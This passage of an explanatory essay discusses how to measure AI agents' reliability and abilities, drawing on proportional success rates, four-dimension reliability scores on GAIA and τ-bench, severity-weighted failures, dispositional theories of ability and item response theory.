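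B's pattern of errors is very valuable if the company can tell in advance which invoices B will get wrong. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with systematic failures is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. At the earlier prices, it costs £2 for a clerk to enter a total and 50p to check one. If an agent gets 90% of 1,000 invoices right, with its errors scattered at random, the clerk has to check every entry and correct 100 of them, which costs £700. If an agent gets all 800 printed invoices right and all 200 photographed ones wrong, it is right only 80% of the time, but the clerk only has to enter the photographed ones herself, which costs £400.

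The proportional account can describe these differences with more than one rate. With a threshold of 90%, A can't reliably do any of the tasks and B can reliably do half of them. An evaluator could also count three correct answers in a row as a success, which would give A a rate of 12.5% and B a rate of 50%. The objection therefore shows that publishing only the 50% is inadequate, but it doesn't show that reliability is something other than a proportion.

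Kikkert makes a related distinction between two kinds of robustness. An agent has local control if she would still succeed in all the situations most like the actual one. An act is globally available to her if she has the option of doing it in many different circumstances. A learner driver may park with full control today but be unable to park in most other places. Someone rolling a die will usually get a number below six wherever she is, but she never has control over the result. System A is like the person rolling the die, while system B has control on half its tasks.

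Kikkert thinks that a high success rate isn't enough for local control because small risks add up. If a translator has a 99% chance of getting each of 200 sentences right, and the chances are independent, she has only a 13% chance of getting the whole text right. A correct translation of the whole text would then be too lucky to count as an exercise of her ability, even if each correct sentence counted as one.

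Kikkert's standard is very strict for a language model that picks its words partly by chance. Running the same model on the same invoice with a different random choice is about as similar a situation as there could be, so a model that fails once in a thousand runs has no local control in the strict sense. A bookkeeper may still be quite happy with that model. Kikkert's framework is compatible with the proportional account, since she describes both kinds of robustness in terms of modal success rates.

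### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues object to judging agents by their average success rate alone. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and score each from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | The average of three scores, for whether the runs agree in outcome, in the actions taken and in the resources used |
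| Robustness | Break some tools, change data formats and reword instructions | The success rate under each change divided by the normal rate, capped at 1, then averaged |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 minus the average squared gap between its confidence and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules in each run | 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

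The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

The outcome part of consistency distinguishes system A from system B. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run has the same result and 0 when the runs split evenly. System B scores 1. System A would score 0 with very many runs per task but about 0.2 with five, because a few runs sometimes agree by luck.

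The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, where they deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds or new bookings. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

*New Paper*, which announced the first draft, describes results for 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It also corrects a mistake readers found in the calculation of outcome consistency. The newest models in it are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra.

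Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, including those for two OpenAI models in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

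| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

More than half of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from about 27 points to 11. But when one success and one failure were picked at random, GPT-5.5 was more confident about the success only 72% of the time, so a manager who checked only its least confident answers would still miss many errors.

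The contrast is starker on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, one agent had an accuracy of 20.0% and a reliability of 0.76, while another had an accuracy of 71.5% and a reliability of 0.82. Their outcome consistency was almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.70.

Part of this result comes from the formula. An agent that fails all its tasks every time has perfect outcome consistency. If its developers improve it until it succeeds half the time on every task, its consistency falls to zero, even though it is now a better agent. An agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 20% accuracy and 0 at 50%. A weak agent therefore starts with an advantage, and much of its consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time.

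The formula is fairer when two agents have about the same accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues' argument is strongest in that case. In response to the objection that reliability is redundant because a good enough model will be reliable anyway, they accept that a model with 100% accuracy is automatically consistent. But they point out that current models are far from 100% on realistic work, and until models get there, two equally accurate ones can fail in very different ways. Their study shows that an agent can remain inconsistent after a large gain in accuracy, though it covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

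Most of these measures are success rates over particular classes of situations. Robustness compares the rate in normal conditions with the rate in altered ones, and calibration uses the rate among attempts in which the agent stated a given confidence. Variation in cost is an exception. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical one. A company could count a run as successful only if it stayed within a spending limit, but it would still struggle to budget if costs varied widely below that limit.

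### When some failures are much worse than others

Two hypothetical agents each attempt 1,000 entries and get 950 right, a success rate of 95%. Each success earns the company £2. The first agent's 50 failures lose £18 each, so the company ends up £1,000 ahead. The second agent makes 49 errors that lose £4 each and one payment to a fraudster that loses £10,000, so the company ends up £8,296 behind.

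A defender of the proportional account can make the threshold depend on how severe the failures are. The break-even rate was c/(b + c), where b is the gain from a success and c is the cost of a failure. For the agent whose failures all cost the same, this is 18/20, or 90%. The other agent's average failure costs about £204, so its threshold is about 99%, and a success rate of 95% is too low.

This gives the right answer, but the company can no longer choose the threshold before the test, because the threshold depends on how badly each agent fails. The average cost is also very uncertain when it depends on one large error. A single £10,000 error in 1,000 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of such errors anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

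Putting severity into the success condition and using two rates is usually better. The company could require the right total on 90% of attempts and no loss above £1,000 on 99.99% of them. Safety engineers already work this way. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Minor faults, such as a broken reading light, don't need to be that rare.

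Their own safety score handles severity less well. It gives a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one with high-severity violations in 1%. Deleting a customer's database may be thousands of times worse than a minor breach, but the score counts it as at most four times worse. An average of severities can hide a rare disaster just as an average of successes can, so an evaluator should publish the number of violations at each severity level.

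Pan and colleagues also hold that safety depends on how often violations occur and on their consequences. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, they also want tests of recoverability and governability, roughly how well a system can recover from a failure and how well people can control it. For example, a wrong entry that a clerk can reverse does far less harm than a payment that has left the country.

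### Ability as a disposition

Some philosophers identify an ability with a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. Michael Fara holds that an agent can do something in certain circumstances if and only if she has the disposition to do it when she tries in those circumstances. Kadri Vihvelin adds that the agent must have some intrinsic property that, together with her trying, would cause her to succeed. On Vihvelin's view, a success rate is evidence that the agent has this property, just as broken glasses are evidence of fragility, but the rate is not the ability itself.

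The view explains why bad luck doesn't remove an ability. In an example from J. L. Austin that Vetter discusses, a gust of wind carries a good golfer's ball away from the hole. He misses, but whatever makes him a good golfer is unchanged. The view also fits how people use abilities to explain success. It seems natural to say that an agent enters many correct totals because it can read invoices. That explanation would be nearly circular if being able to read invoices just meant entering many correct totals.

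Vetter and Jaster reject dispositional accounts of ability, partly because of people who can't try. They imagine Betty, whose coma prevents her from having any thoughts but leaves intact every mechanism that leads from one thought to the next. She is still disposed to add 279 and 315 if she tries, but in one good sense she can't add them. Fara would reply that nothing is disposed to respond to a condition it can't be in. Randolph Clarke objected that salt would then stop being soluble whenever somebody sealed it in an unbreakable container. Vihvelin says that Betty lacks other dispositions that are part of the full ability, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires. Vetter and Jaster answer that the coma could leave those intact too, and block only what would trigger them.

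Betty resembles the earlier model that refuses every request for malware. On a dispositional account, that model could still have the ability if whatever would produce the code is intact. On the success view, it also has the ability, because the situations that count include ones where its refusal training is different.

Vetter draws a different dispositional account from Gilbert Ryle, Ernest Sosa and John Greco. It leaves out trying and treats an ability as a disposition to do a thing successfully whenever one does it at all. This account fits a poet whose best lines come to her while she washes dishes and never when she tries. But it makes some abilities trivial, because anyone who raises an arm has raised it successfully. Even UNIFORM, the model that picks tokens at random, succeeds in entering the right total whenever it enters the right total.

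The dispute with the proportional account may be smaller than it looks. Manley and Wasserman, whose work inspired Jaster's, think that having a disposition means responding in a suitable proportion of cases. If they are right, Fara's account is close to a proportional one. Vihvelin's is still a rival because it requires an internal cause.

Vetter doesn't offer a replacement, but her warning applies to both sides. Philosophers tend to start from a familiar ability, such as piano playing, and apply their conclusions to harder cases. If no single account fits all abilities, applying them that way needs its own justification, and so does applying conclusions about darts players to language models.

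### Ability as a hidden level

Researchers who design exams have long used another approach, item response theory. It treats each answer as indirect evidence of a level of ability that nobody can observe. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

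A system has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question two units below its level, θ, a 50% chance at its level, and a 12% chance two units above. Once an evaluator has estimated θ from questions of known difficulty, she can predict the system's results on new ones. Prunty and colleagues' comparison with the high jumper rests on this idea.

A system's level improves most on a plain success rate for a system like B. If the tasks B always fails are the harder half, its level predicts every result, while its 50% success rate doesn't help predict any of them. For system A, which does equally well on easy and hard tasks, the success rate is already the best possible forecast. The simple formula fits neither system exactly, because it assumes that every system's chances of success fall with difficulty along the same curve.

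That assumption can be wrong in other ways, and evaluators can test it. The planning paper compares the hypothesis that one ability governs all planning tasks with the hypothesis that several do, and presents evidence for two. A single score for planning is harder to justify if a model can be good at one kind of planning and poor at the other.

Evaluators also need to know how difficult a new task is before any system has tried it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out the method Prunty and colleagues later used, in which questions are rated against written criteria. The ratings don't depend on which systems took the test. The paper reports high predictive power on new tasks and benchmarks.

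*Beyond Scores* (2026) tested predictions of this kind on 41 models. It links each question to a set of detailed abilities, estimates each model's level on them from one group of questions, and predicts which questions in another group the model will get right. The predictions are scored by how often a question the model answered correctly had received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. The method did significantly better than the alternatives in all nine scenarios, including some where the new questions came from other benchmarks and drew on a different mix of abilities. Predictions from the model's overall accuracy and from standard item response theory both scored 0.50, the level expected from guessing, and random predictions averaged 0.49.

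Those are weak baselines. Overall accuracy gives every new question the same prediction, so it can't rank one above another and scores 0.50. Standard item response theory has the same problem here, because the test assigned every new question the same neutral difficulty. The result shows that knowing which abilities a question needs helps predict whether it will be answered correctly, but not that the predicted probabilities are accurate, since halving all of them would leave the ranking unchanged. A company that needs a 99% success rate would have to check the probabilities themselves.

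*Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes a more demanding test for coding agents, in which a model trained on three benchmarks predicts results on a fourth. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) likewise treats transfer between settings as harder than prediction within one. This kind of transfer matters most to a buyer because no benchmark has covered her own work.

A defender of the proportional account can use all of this without believing in hidden levels of ability, by treating a level of ability as a summary of many success rates. In the formula, p is the success rate over tasks of difficulty b, and θ is the difficulty at which that rate is 50%. METR's time horizons work the same way, with the time a task takes humans in place of difficulty.

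### What remains in dispute

Two invoice agents could have the same success rate on every class of invoice anyone could describe, including kinds that nobody has sent yet, even though one reads the page and the other works by a process nobody understands. If the second agent lacks whatever internal property Vihvelin requires, she can say that only the first is able to read invoices. On the proportional account, both are equally able. The proportional account seems better for a buyer's purposes, because a buyer could never notice the difference.

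Nobody can test every class of invoice, so how each agent works still matters, as it did with the landlord's agent. Defenders of the proportional account use the mechanism to estimate success rates on classes that haven't been tested, while their opponents use measured success rates to infer how the agent works.

The two sides also disagree about what a capability explains. Suppose the agent gets a badly smudged total right and a manager asks why. On the proportional account, "because it can read smudged totals" means only that the agent usually gets such totals right. That rules out a fluke, but finding the cause requires studying the inside of the model.
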